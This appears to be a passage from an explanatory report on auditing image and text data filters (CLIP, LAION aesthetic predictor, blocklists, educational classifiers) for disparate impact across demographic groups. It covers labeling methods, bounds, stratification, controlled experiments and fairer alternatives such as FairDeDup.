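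That makes regression a poor fit for labels based on images or captions, because the filter scores the same material. It could suit a text filter if the auditor had authors' surnames from a record the filter never reads. Even then, weak proxies are a problem. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tests a probability-based estimator on 30,162 census records by hiding each person's race and comparing the estimates with the recorded answers. The estimates were far off when the proxy carried little information. Fisher and colleagues recommend checking the condition number, a standard measure of how much small changes in the data would change the answer, before trusting any such estimate.

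### Bounding the disparity

An auditor who rejects all of these assumptions can still calculate the highest and lowest disparities that fit the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that proxies usually cannot provide more than this range. Even unlimited data cannot determine the exact disparity unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the decision.

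The second lender shows how the bounds work. It approved 73 of the 100 people in the rich neighborhood. Of those 100 people, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B, so group B got between 3 and 30 of the approvals. In the poor neighborhood, group B got anywhere from none to all of the 27 approvals. Group B therefore got between 3 and 57 of the 100 approvals, and group A got the rest. Each group has 100 people, so the impact ratio is between 3/97 = 0.03 and 57/43 = 1.33.

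Such a wide range is common. Kallus and colleagues calculated bounds for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies, and could not rule out a gap of zero. Their bounds were more informative for a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, because certain genes predict both race and the right dose well. The bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the formula was less likely to identify Asian patients than others.

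For a strict filter, the bounds are nearly useless. If 3,000 of 10,000 images show women and the filter keeps five images, the counts alone are consistent with anywhere from zero to five of the kept images showing women. But the auditor can look at those five images, which a lender's auditor usually cannot do with applicants.

### Missing labels

A wrong label puts an image in the wrong group. A missing label removes it from the comparison altogether, so the ratio describes only the images that remain. If s is the share of a group's images that have a label, the group's true pass rate is

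p = s × (pass rate with a label) + (1 − s) × (pass rate without one)

Images whose captions name a group are an unrepresentative sample of that group's images, and s, the share they make up, is often small. If captions identify one in ten images of women, the keyword search misses nine-tenths of the images that determine the true pass rate. Correcting every wrong label among the images it found would not account for those it missed.

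Dropping uncertain labels causes the same problem. In the audit by Hong and colleagues, the impact ratio for women was 0.87 across all single-face images, but 0.90 on the half that their neighbor method labeled confidently. Subtracting the counts for that half from the full counts gives a ratio of roughly 0.84 for the images left out, assuming that the disagreements between the two methods cancel out. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the missing images resemble the rest. Girrbach and colleagues found that raising the confidence threshold for their race classifier increased the share of people labeled white, so a stricter threshold also changes who is in the audit.

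An auditor should at least report how many items have no label and what share of them the filter keeps. For hiring software under New York City's bias audit law, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) similarly requires companies to disclose how many candidates have no known race or gender, and to carry any errors from guessed labels through to the impact ratio.

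### Drawing a hand-labeled sample

The most reliable remedy is to have people label a sample of the images, drawn separately from the kept and removed sets:

1. Split the pool into kept and removed items and count each set. Call the counts K and M.
2. Draw a random sample from each set, including items that have no machine label.
3. Shuffle the samples together and have at least two people label every image without seeing the filter's decision or the machine label.
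4. Calculate the group's share of the kept sample (x) and of the removed sample (y), and scale up:

pass rate = Kx / (Kx + My)

Suppose an auditor does this for the LAION-Aesthetics 6.5+ set, which has about 625,000 images from a pool of 1.2 billion, and labels 1,000 kept images and 1,000 removed ones. In these invented results, the kept sample has 300 images of women and 200 of men, and the removed sample has 150 of women and 200 of men. The pass rates are 0.104% for women and 0.052% for men, so the impact ratio for men is 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.66. The whole interval is below 0.80, so 2,000 hand labels would be enough to show that the filter fails the four-fifths rule.

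A simple random sample of 2,000 images from the whole pool would be almost useless because the filter keeps only about 0.05% of the pool. The sample would contain about one kept image on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To get 1,000 kept images this way, auditors would have to label about two million.

Hand labels can also correct machine labels that cover the whole pool. In the gift shop example, 300 of the 320 kept images labeled as men really show men (94%), compared with 700 of the 880 removed ones (80%). Applying these two rates separately gives 300 kept and 700 removed images of men, and the same for women, so the false disparity disappears. A single error rate for the whole pool would have hidden the difference in label accuracy between kept and removed images.

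Rare groups require an extra step, because a sample of 1,000 would contain about one image of a group that makes up 0.1% of the pool. The auditor can divide the kept and removed sets further by machine label, take extra images from the rare group's label, and weight the results back to the true proportions. Some of the sample must still come from the other labels and from unlabeled images, because those contain the group members that the labeling missed. Girrbach and colleagues chose their 648 validation images by predicted gender and race, which is a good way to check the labels in general but does not show whether the errors differ between images that a later filter would keep and those it would remove.

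### What appearance cannot settle

Hand labels of this kind record only perceived identity, so labeling more images makes the corrected ratio more precise but does not bring it closer to the ratio based on how people identify themselves. Agreement between annotators does not solve this, because two annotators can make the same wrong assumption about the person in an image.

An auditor can at least calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the result. In the invented LAION sample, the impact ratio for men would reach 0.8 if 58 of the 300 kept images labeled as women (19%) showed people who identify as men, with no other errors. That much error in one direction is hard to believe for gender. It is much more plausible for race, since the two people who labeled Girrbach's images often disagreed.

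Sexual orientation, religion and nonbinary identity are even harder to label, because photos usually give no reliable sign of them, and neither do most web pages for their authors. Unless people state these identities themselves, auditors can't use a validation sample to measure how a filter treats these groups. They can only report how the filter treats the words that name them.

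## What audits of filters have found, and what explains the differences

Audits have found disparities in CLIP filters, aesthetic predictors, blocklists and learned text classifiers. Some disparities are mild, while in others the ratio between groups' retention rates is far below four-fifths. Nearly all of these audits compare existing images or pages, so they can show that a filter keeps a smaller share of one group's material but not why. A few recent experiments change one feature of an image or text at a time, which gets closer to the cause.

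### CLIP filters

Hong and colleagues' audit of DataComp's CLIP filter is the easiest to convert into impact ratios, because they report pass rates by caption, face, language and website.

| Comparison | Pass rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Images of women and of men, by Amazon's labels | 24.8% and 28.6% | 0.87 |
| Images of Black women and of Black men, by the neighbor method | 29% and 35% | 0.83 |
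| Captions in other languages and in English | 20% and 48% | 0.42 |

Only the pass rates in the first row fit both the ratio of 0.87 calculated earlier and the reported gap of 3.8 percentage points.

A ratio of 0.87 passes the four-fifths rule, but it averages gaps that run in opposite directions. In the youngest age groups, images of girls were more common than images of boys and more likely to pass the filter. Above age 20, images of men were more common than images of women and more likely to pass. Both are cases of exclusion amplification, in which a filter further reduces the share of a group that was already less common.

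The pattern fits age and language fairly well, but not race. White faces made up 66.8% of the images that the neighbor method labeled, yet they had the second-lowest pass rate, above only Asian faces. Black faces had the highest. Even images of Black women passed 29% of the time, compared with an average of about 26% for all faces with a gender label from the same method. The race labels are unreliable, so the exact order may be wrong, but these results show no sign that the filter simply keeps more of whatever is already common.

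The clearest result for captions is that those with the LGBTQ+ terms "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed much less often than those with other identity words. Hong and colleagues chart the pass rates, so a ratio can be calculated for each term. The low rates are a little surprising because CLIP was not built to detect offensive content.

Pornography may be part of the explanation, since adult websites use several of the same words. Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit captions from sites with adult or violent content, and only 11 of them (5%) passed the CLIP filter. If captions like these make up a large share of the matches for "lesbian", they would lower its pass rate even if CLIP scored the other matches normally. Recalculating the rates without adult sites would show how much of the gap remains.

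The results by country resemble those by language. Most of the country-specific web domains with the lowest pass rates belonged to non-Western countries, and the team found a similar pattern when they located websites by their servers. An obvious possible cause is CLIP's English training data. When the team looked only at English captions, the gaps between Western and non-Western countries shrank, and some disappeared. Language therefore seems to explain only part of the geographic gap.

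### The aesthetic predictor

Taylor and colleagues' PMI figures can be converted to impact ratios once the base of the logarithm is known. Images whose captions mention women were more likely to be included in the LAION-Aesthetics 6.5+ set than those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people, which were included less often than chance would predict. Images whose captions mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to be included than those whose captions mention Jews or Muslims.

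The religious differences are hard to interpret because the predictor uses only the image. Captions with "Hindu" or "Buddhist" may often accompany travel photos of temples and festivals. If so, the result reflects how the predictor scores travel photos more than how it scores pictures of believers.

The LGBTQ+ results rest on few images. The 6.5+ set has 102 captions that match "gay" and 20 that match "lesbian", and the other LGBTQ+ words have even fewer. The 95% interval for a ratio extends at least a factor of 1.2 in each direction for "gay" and 1.55 for "lesbian". The ratio for "gay" is therefore fairly precise, but the true gap for "lesbian" could be much larger or smaller than the one measured.

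The Metropolitan Museum of Art records each work's department, so the museum results don't rely on guesses about groups. Of 2,289 works in European Paintings, 35 (1.5%) scored 6.5 or more. None of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania did, and neither did any Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian work, so the impact ratio for each of those departments is 0.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Of the cityscapes, 11.7% scored at least 6.5, compared with 4.9% of portraits, 3.8% of landscapes and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Much of the lead for cityscapes comes from two French painters, Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard; 376 of their 384 works scored that high. If WikiArt classes all of these as cityscapes, the remaining cityscapes pass at 3.9%, about the same rate as landscapes.

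Taylor and colleagues connect the high scores for women to the "male gaze" in Western art, the habit of depicting women for the pleasure of male viewers. The WikiArt data complicate this explanation, because only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or more, about a thirtieth of the rate for portraits. A simple preference for sexualized pictures of women should have given nudes higher scores, though photographs could be different.

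### Text filters

The oldest of these audits found some of the largest gaps. Dodge and colleagues measured how often the C4 blocklist removed documents in different dialects of English, using dialect labels from a classifier trained on tweets. The last two columns below are calculated from their removal rates.

| Dialect label | Removed | Impact ratio, from pass rates | Removal rate relative to White-aligned |
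|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.62 | 6.8 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.72 | 5.2 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1 | 1 |

Dodge and colleagues also found that, among documents containing identity words, the blocklist was most likely to remove those that mentioned sexual orientations. They read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most of the removals were what the blocklist's users wanted, but about 22% of the documents for "lesbian" and 36% of those for "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

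OpenAI's GPT-3 filter selected pages for their resemblance to text such as Wikipedia. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They knew where each school was, so they could use census data about the area instead of guessing who wrote each article.

They then ran a regression on 968 of the schools to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Articles from an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than articles from an entirely urban one. The score rose by about 1 point for each doubling of local home values, and for each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree. Together, these effects predict a gap of about 12 points between a school in an urban county where homes cost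 $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees, and one in a rural county where homes cost $100,000 and 20% do.

The subject of an article mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Each doubling of length raised the score by 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The filter's scores also matched other measures of quality poorly. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the assigned topic predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

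These are average scores, so they don't provide an impact ratio. To calculate one, an auditor would first have to pick a cutoff and count how many articles from each type of school exceed it.

Lucy and colleagues found that filters also treat websites differently by topic and region. One filter raised the share of sites about cleaning services from 2.2% to 4.3%, which means these sites passed at about twice the average rate. A filter that favors certain topics can produce a gap in pass rates between groups when the groups tend to write about different things.

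More recently, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 learned filters for language, toxicity and quality on two sets of web pages. One set was in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and the other was in what the paper calls White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so training on formal prose does not always produce this gap.

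They also report average scores, so there is again no impact ratio. The White Mainstream English pages were about 54% longer on average than the other set. In Gururangan and colleagues' regression on opinion pieces, a length difference of that size would correspond to about 5 points. Length could therefore explain some of the gap, at least for filters that score longer pages higher.

The same team provides figures for a rough impact ratio on a current educational filter. They used the tweet-trained classifier to label documents in 12 text datasets. The classifier labeled about 0.03% of FineWeb, a large web dataset, as African American Language, compared with 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which contains the FineWeb pages that score at least 3 on Hugging Face's educational classifier. This cutoff keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process),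 according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

Dividing the second share by the first, using the underlying counts, gives 0.032, so the labeled pages passed at about 3% of the average rate. The two counts may not cover the same crawls, and the FineWeb figure comes from a sample, but neither problem is likely to explain such a low ratio.

The labels are a more serious problem. Three native speakers of African American Language checked 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out of C4. Even where the classifier was at least 90% confident, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which it makes sense for an educational filter to remove.

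Even if only 23% of the FineWeb pages labeled as African American Language are really in the dialect, and all the labeled pages that passed are among them, those pages would pass at most 0.032 / 0.23 = 0.14 times as often as the average page. This calculation leaves out pages in the dialect that the classifier missed.

The gap is probably real, but dialect may not be the direct cause. Much of the African American Language on the web is in song lyrics and social media posts, which are rarely educational in any dialect. When Deas and colleagues compared three kinds of African American Language text, 11 of the 16 filters were most likely to keep conversation transcripts, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than hip hop lyrics.

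The choice of target also seems to matter. DCLM also used a learned filter, and *SmolLM2* (2025) describes it as more conversational than FineWeb-Edu. About 0.01% of DCLM is labeled African American Language, roughly ten times the share in FineWeb-Edu.

### Group membership or something correlated with it

Hong and colleagues caution that their pass rates do not prove causation, because one group's images may come more often from websites that write careful captions. That difference in sources could easily produce a large disparity. In an invented example, a CLIP filter passes 60% of images from stock photo sites and 20% of images from blogs, regardless of who is in them. Half of group A's images and a quarter of group B's are on stock photo sites, and the rest are on blogs. The filter therefore passes 40% of group A's images and 30% of group B's, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths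 threshold.

| Source | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photo sites | 300 of 500 pass (60%) | 150 of 250 pass (60%) | 1.00 |
| Blogs | 100 of 500 pass (20%) | 150 of 750 pass (20%) | 1.00 |
| All images | 400 of 1,000 pass (40%) | 300 of 1,000 pass (30%) | 0.75 |

The overall ratio fails the four-fifths rule, but the ratio within each source is exactly 1. Splitting the pool by a third factor and comparing the groups within each part is called stratification. With many sources, an auditor can combine the results into one adjusted ratio by giving both groups the same mix of sources:

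adjusted ratio = Σ wₛ bₛ / Σ wₛ aₛ

Here wₛ is source s's share of the whole pool, and aₛ and bₛ are the two groups' pass rates within that source. In the example, stock photo sites supply 37.5% of the images. The adjusted pass rate for both groups is therefore 0.375 × 60% + 0.625 × 20% = 35%, and the adjusted ratio is 1.

In Hong and colleagues' audit of the CLIP filter, stock photo sites had a pass rate 20 percentage points above that of any other category of website. Images of a group that rarely appears in stock photos would therefore pass less often, even if CLIP's scores did not depend on who is in the picture.

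But an adjusted ratio of 1 explains a disparity without removing it. Group B still loses a larger share of its images, and the model still trains on fewer of them. Any fixed rule will look fair if the auditor stratifies by the thing it selects on. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* would look fair after stratifying by diploma, because everyone with a diploma met it and everyone without one failed, whatever their race. Similarly, images with the same CLIP score always get the same decision, so stratifying by the score would give every group a ratio of 1, however large the overall disparity was.

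Stratification is more informative when it separates two explanations that people disagree about. In the museum data, for example, the African, ancient American and Oceanian department did far worse than European Paintings, but its collection differs in both medium and culture, so either could explain the gap. The table uses a cutoff of 6 because very few works reach 6.5.

| Department | Works | Scored 6 or more | Median score |
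|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 (21.1%) | 5.73 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 (4.1%) | 4.93 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 12 (0.03%) | 4.72 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas, and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 3 (0.02%) | 4.65 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 (0.11%) | 4.56 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 (0.02%) | 4.29 |

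European sculpture and decorative arts score about as low as African, ancient American and Oceanian art, with nearly the same median. At the European department's pass rate, 6,191 works would produce only about two scores of 6 or more, and would produce none about 14% of the time. Greek and Roman art, which is also Western, has the lowest median in the museum. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, realistic pictures may explain part of their result, and these figures suggest that this preference explains most of it.

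A fairer test of cultural bias would compare pictures with pictures. For example, the museum's records list the medium of each work, so someone could compare the scores of the Islamic department's Persian and Indian manuscript paintings with those of European paintings. But even if culture had no effect within a medium, a predictor that gives objects low scores would still keep very little art from traditions that museums represent mostly with objects.

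### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can only stratify by factors that someone has recorded. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, avoided this limit by editing 210 photos of real faces. The edits made the skin lighter or darker in several steps, by up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale, and left the rest of each photo unchanged. Four scoring models, including LAION's aesthetic predictor, then rated all the versions.

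Lightening and darkening a face both lowered its score from the LAION predictor, by about 0.07 points on a scale of roughly one to ten. If lighter skin alone raised scores, lightening should have raised the score. Xu calls the pattern a fidelity preference, because the model gives altered photos lower scores than the originals. Scores also tilted slightly toward lighter skin, by about 0.03 points.

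To check whether the penalty was specific to skin, Xu made the same lightness changes to everything in the photo except the skin. The resulting penalty was 0.81 times as large as the penalty for changing the skin, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.19, so the two were statistically indistinguishable. Blurring the photo lowered the score about six times as much as changing the skin. These controls are fairly convincing evidence that the LAION predictor penalized the editing itself.

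The other three models behaved differently. PickScore also penalized changes to skin lightness but gave higher scores to strongly blurred photos, which is odd for a measure of quality. ImageReward responded at most weakly to skin lightness, and HPSv2 almost not at all. "Fidelity preference" therefore reasonably describes the LAION predictor but not these scorers in general.

Xu repeated the experiment on 54 faces made by SDXL, an image generator. This time, darkening the faces raised the LAION score. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions shifted the skin darker by about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use for skin type. The shift did not appear with real photos, so someone who had tested only generated faces would have reported a strong bias toward dark skin.

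Xu attributes the difference to the way SDXL renders faces with different skin tones. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because each comparison used versions of the same face, so differences between faces should cancel out. Alternatively, SDXL may make skin look too bright or too smooth, so that darkening it makes the picture look more like a photo. Either way, the result is a good reason to distrust audits that use only generated images.

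The experiment has no pool and no cutoff, so it cannot provide an impact ratio. Xu split the 210 faces into seven racial groups of about 30 each and looked for differences in the size or direction of the penalty. Only HPSv2 had differences that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Groups this small give the experiment little power to detect differences, so the lack of a significant difference for the LAION predictor is weak evidence that it treats the groups equally.

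Few attributes can be edited this cleanly. When Xu made bodies wider or narrower, the stretching distorted the picture, and the scores varied with the amount of distortion rather than body width. Age and gender would probably be at least as hard to edit, since changing them means altering hair, clothes and facial features together.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and ran them through the FineWeb-Edu classifier again. The decision changed from remove to keep for about 7% of the documents. This is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 9% of its pool by tokens, although the documents they tested may not be typical of the web.

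The experiment did not involve demographic groups, so it has no impact ratio either. But it shows that style alone can determine whether a page passes. Groups that write in less encyclopedic styles could therefore lose more of their pages, even when the content is equally educational.

### Why the results can all be true

Xu's finding seems to conflict with *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which found strong racial preferences in similar models. The paper studied reward models, which score images for how much people would like them or how well they match a text prompt. Developers use these models to train image generators and sometimes to filter datasets.

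One of their tests used matched sets of images in which the person's apparent race or gender changes while the scene stays roughly the same. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was negative, such as "dishonest". For prompts about jobs, images tended to score higher when the person's gender matched that of most workers in the job. The team reports average ranks and score differences, but anyone with the scores could calculate an impact ratio by choosing a cutoff and comparing the share of each group's images that exceed it.

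In another test, they used the reward models to adjust generated images toward higher scores, with prompts that did not mention race. Of the images that initially showed people who were not white, 89% ended up looking white with HPS and 76% with ImageReward. Adjusting images with PickScore also increased the share that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe, by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This supports Taylor and colleagues' concern about sexualized images, although the scoring model and its use were different.

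Xu changed only the lightness of the skin, while the matched sets used by Abdel Magid's team also change hair, facial features and everything else that makes a person look white or Asian. The results for HPS are some evidence that this difference matters. Choosing the version of Xu's generated faces with the highest HPSv2 score made skin darker, yet HPS ranked white people first in the matched sets. Skin lightness alone therefore probably does not explain the ranking.

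Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that images in a matched set sometimes differ in details other than race, such as earrings, facial hair or the background, and that it isn't clear what it would mean to change only a person's race. The images are also artificial, and Xu found that results for generated faces did not carry over to photos. The size of these racial preferences therefore needs checking on photos before anyone applies it to a filter for web images.

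CLIP's treatment of a group can depend heavily on the setting. In matched sets, where every group had the same prompts and similar scenes, Abdel Magid and colleagues found that CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last among racial groups. In Hong and colleagues' audit of web data, images of Black people had the highest pass rate. Web images each have their own caption, and the images of Black people in that sample may have come more often from sites with descriptive captions. Such differences in the pool can outweigh a model's bias against a group.

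An invented aesthetic predictor shows how the three kinds of audit can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose it responds only to studio lighting and passes every photo that has it. On the web, 40% of group A's photos have studio lighting and 20% of group B's do:

- An audit of web images finds an impact ratio of 0.5 for group B.
- An experiment that edits skin tone in single photos finds no effect at all.
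- An image generator happens to give group B studio lighting more often, so an audit of generated images finds that the predictor favors group B.

The first audit is the right one for a developer who wants to know what a filter does to a dataset, because it measures the images the filter will process. The editing experiment is more useful for deciding what to fix. In this example, changing how the predictor treats lighting would remove the gap, but removing information about skin tone from it would have no effect.

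A similar experiment could help explain why the CLIP filter removes so many captions about LGBTQ+ people. An auditor could take captions that mention a woman, insert the word "lesbian", and score each new caption against the same image. Adding any word that the picture doesn't show would probably lower the score, so the test would need control words such as "left-handed", much as Xu used changes to the background. If "lesbian" lowered scores more than the control words did, CLIP would be penalizing the word itself. If the drop were the same, the removals would more likely be due to the websites and images that usually accompany the word, or to CLIP's general difficulty with anything a picture can't show.

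## Judging whether a filter is justified and whether a fairer one exists

An employer can defend a test with adverse impact by showing that it predicts job performance, but no image or web page comes with a true quality label. Developers of data filters instead rely on people's ratings of individual items and on the benchmark scores of models trained on the items the filter keeps.

### Human ratings as evidence

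The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor learned from human ratings, so its scores have some connection to what people like, but it matters whose ratings it used. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings to three sets of images, one of which they found only through an unlisted video by Schuhmann, who built the predictor.

| Rating set | Images | Share of training images | Raters | Median ratings per image |
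|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 60% | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 34% | 294 AI enthusiasts, who rated AI-generated images | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

Schuhmann chose the network's design by looking at the results, and included each set once because that best suited his "subjective taste". About 40% of the training images therefore come from sets where a typical score is one enthusiast's opinion. If training weighted all images equally, one such opinion counted as much as the average of about 200 contest votes. In the AI-generated set, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings.

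The scores also measure different things. Contest voters compared photos on a set theme, such as skyscapes, while the enthusiasts rated each image on its own. The AVA paper found that photos in contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to score gloomy pictures lower. The paper also found that voters disagreed most about unconventional photos, but the predictor learned only from average scores, which don't show this disagreement.

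A developer could test the predictor on ratings held back from training, but a good result would only show that it predicts these raters' scores. Raghavan and Kim describe a similar problem in hiring, which they call label bias. If managers undervalue women's work, a model that predicts their performance reviews can look accurate and still be unfair to women. A better test would be to collect new ratings from the image generator's intended users, for images on both sides of the cutoff, and check whether the predictor's scores agree equally well with raters from different countries.

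Some text filters, such as FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier, learn from ratings supplied by a language model instead of people, in this case on a scale from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students rate each of 100 web pages using the same instructions, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower, a large difference when the usual cutoff is 3. However, they had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after Wikipedia-style rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. A higher cutoff would fix the problem if the language model inflated every page's score equally, but it may inflate scores more for some styles of writing.

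### Benchmark gains as evidence

The second justification for a filter is that models learn better from the filtered data. DataComp provides the clearest evidence for image filters. The table shows how many percentage points two of its filters added to the trained model's results, compared with no filtering. The combined filter keeps pairs that pass the CLIP filter and whose images resemble those in ImageNet.

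| Pairs in the pool | CLIP filter, ImageNet | CLIP filter, 38-test average | Combined filter, ImageNet | Combined filter, 38-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | +2.6 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| 128 million | +9.7 | +7.0 | +12.1 | +7.0 |
| 1.28 billion | +11.9 | +9.2 | +17.2 | +10.0 |
| 12.8 billion | +4.1 | +2.9 | +6.9 | +4.2 |

Gadre and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of the pool, and these never did better than models trained on the whole pool. The gains must therefore come from which pairs the filter keeps, not from the smaller size of the dataset. This is decent evidence that CLIP filtering serves a legitimate purpose.

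Benchmark accuracy is weaker evidence that the disparities are necessary, because the benchmark can share the filter's bias. To build the combined filter, Gadre's team dropped every image whose caption their software did not identify as English. They sorted the remaining images into 100,000 clusters and kept the clusters closest to ImageNet's training images. They then tested the resulting model on ImageNet, among other benchmarks. They had removed near-copies of the test images from the pool so the model could not memorize the answers, but the filter still favored the kinds of pictures that appear in the test. At the largest scale, adding the ImageNet step to the CLIP filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points but the 38-test average by only 1.3. That average includes ImageNet and six related test sets, so it is not an independent check either.

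Hong and colleagues criticize dataset builders more broadly for choosing cutoffs to improve scores on particular benchmarks without defining quality or measuring the effects on society. If a filter removes most pictures of homes in poor countries, and no benchmark includes such homes, the loss will not show up in the scores.

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that this happens. The team trained CLIP-like image-text models on different versions of the same web dataset. One version had only pairs with English captions, and another had pairs in all languages, with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model was trained on 10 billion examples, and the team trained three models on each version to measure random variation.

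The English-only models did better on the standard tests, by 2.1 points on ImageNet and about 5 points on COCO, which tests whether a model can match images with captions. But they did 5.6 points worse at recognizing landmarks around the world. They also did worse on photos of household objects from 63 countries, especially those from poor homes. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households was 32.5 points for the English-only models and 27.4 points for the models with translated captions. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would have concluded that the English filter was justified.

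Text filters have a similar problem. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers like GPT-3's, which compare web pages with a set of good text. An ideal one, trained on equal numbers of both, gives a page the score

s = g / (g + w)

where g is how common that kind of page is in the good set and w is how common it is on the web. Suppose the classifier could recognize only a page's topic. If recipes make up 4% of the good set and 8% of the web, they score 4 / (4 + 8) = 0.33. If physics lessons make up 2% of the good set and 0.5% of the web, they score 0.8. Recipes lose because they are common on the web, even though the good set contains twice as many of them. Groups that mostly write about common topics would lose more of their pages, however well they write.

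Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But it often made them worse at predicting text from the good set itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered data. The pages the classifiers selected also tended to resemble the benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifiers' scores measure something closer to similarity of style or subject than general quality. These findings support using such a filter to build a model that answers science questions, but they are a poor reason to call the removed pages low quality.

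### What counts as a less discriminatory alternative

Even a well-justified filter may have a fairer alternative. Under the strict definition in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these counts. The paper also develops a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists when outcomes are known only for the people selected. Employers have this problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Filter developers can avoid it by training a model on some of the items the filter removed.

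Companies might object that a fairer algorithm does not exist or that finding it would take too much computation. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) concludes that both objections have some merit but are weak. Mathematical limits on combining accuracy with low disparity apply only to algorithms that are already highly accurate, so they are unlikely to matter in practice. Finding the least discriminatory algorithm is computationally hard, but finding one that is nearly as good is not.

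A developer looking for a fairer filter still needs to know when to stop. Retraining a model can produce versions that perform equally well but have different disparities. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for calculating an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. The developer can stop once that limit is too small to matter, and show the calculation to a court.

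This would be practical for the LAION predictor, because its small network takes little compute to retrain. But the limit covers only further retraining of the same kind. If the disparity comes from the contest voters' taste, every retrained version could have it, and the developer would need different ratings.

Searching for a fairer filter takes more compute when each candidate requires training a new CLIP model. DataComp's largest runs took 81 hours on 512 graphics processors, while its smallest took four hours on one. Its filters ranked similarly at different scales, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, so a developer could compare many filters in small runs and train large models only for the best few. But the combined filter, which was the best on average at the largest scale, did worse than the plain CLIP filter at the smallest.

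### FairDeDup

Slyman, Lee and colleagues, in *FairDeDup*, tested an alternative for a different kind of filter, one that removes near-duplicate images. The standard method, SemDeDup, sorts images into clusters, finds sets of near-duplicates within each cluster, and keeps the image in each set that is farthest from the cluster's center. FairDeDup changes only how that image is chosen. It uses CLIP to measure how well each image matches descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. From each set, it keeps the image that best matches whichever description has the weakest match so far in that cluster.

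The team used each method to remove half of LAION-400M and then trained CLIP models on the rest. Each gap in the table is the difference between two groups in how often a model recognized what a person was, usually their occupation.

| | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, right answer in top five | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Gender gap, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
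| Gender gap, worst category | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin tone gap, worst category | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Gap between middle-aged and young people, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |

FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on gender and skin tone with almost no loss of accuracy: its largest drop on any of the six main accuracy tests was 0.8 points compared with using all the data. But it increased the average gap between middle-aged and young people, so it fails a strict definition that also covers age. The comparison also appears to use only one trained model per dataset, so the smaller differences could be noise.

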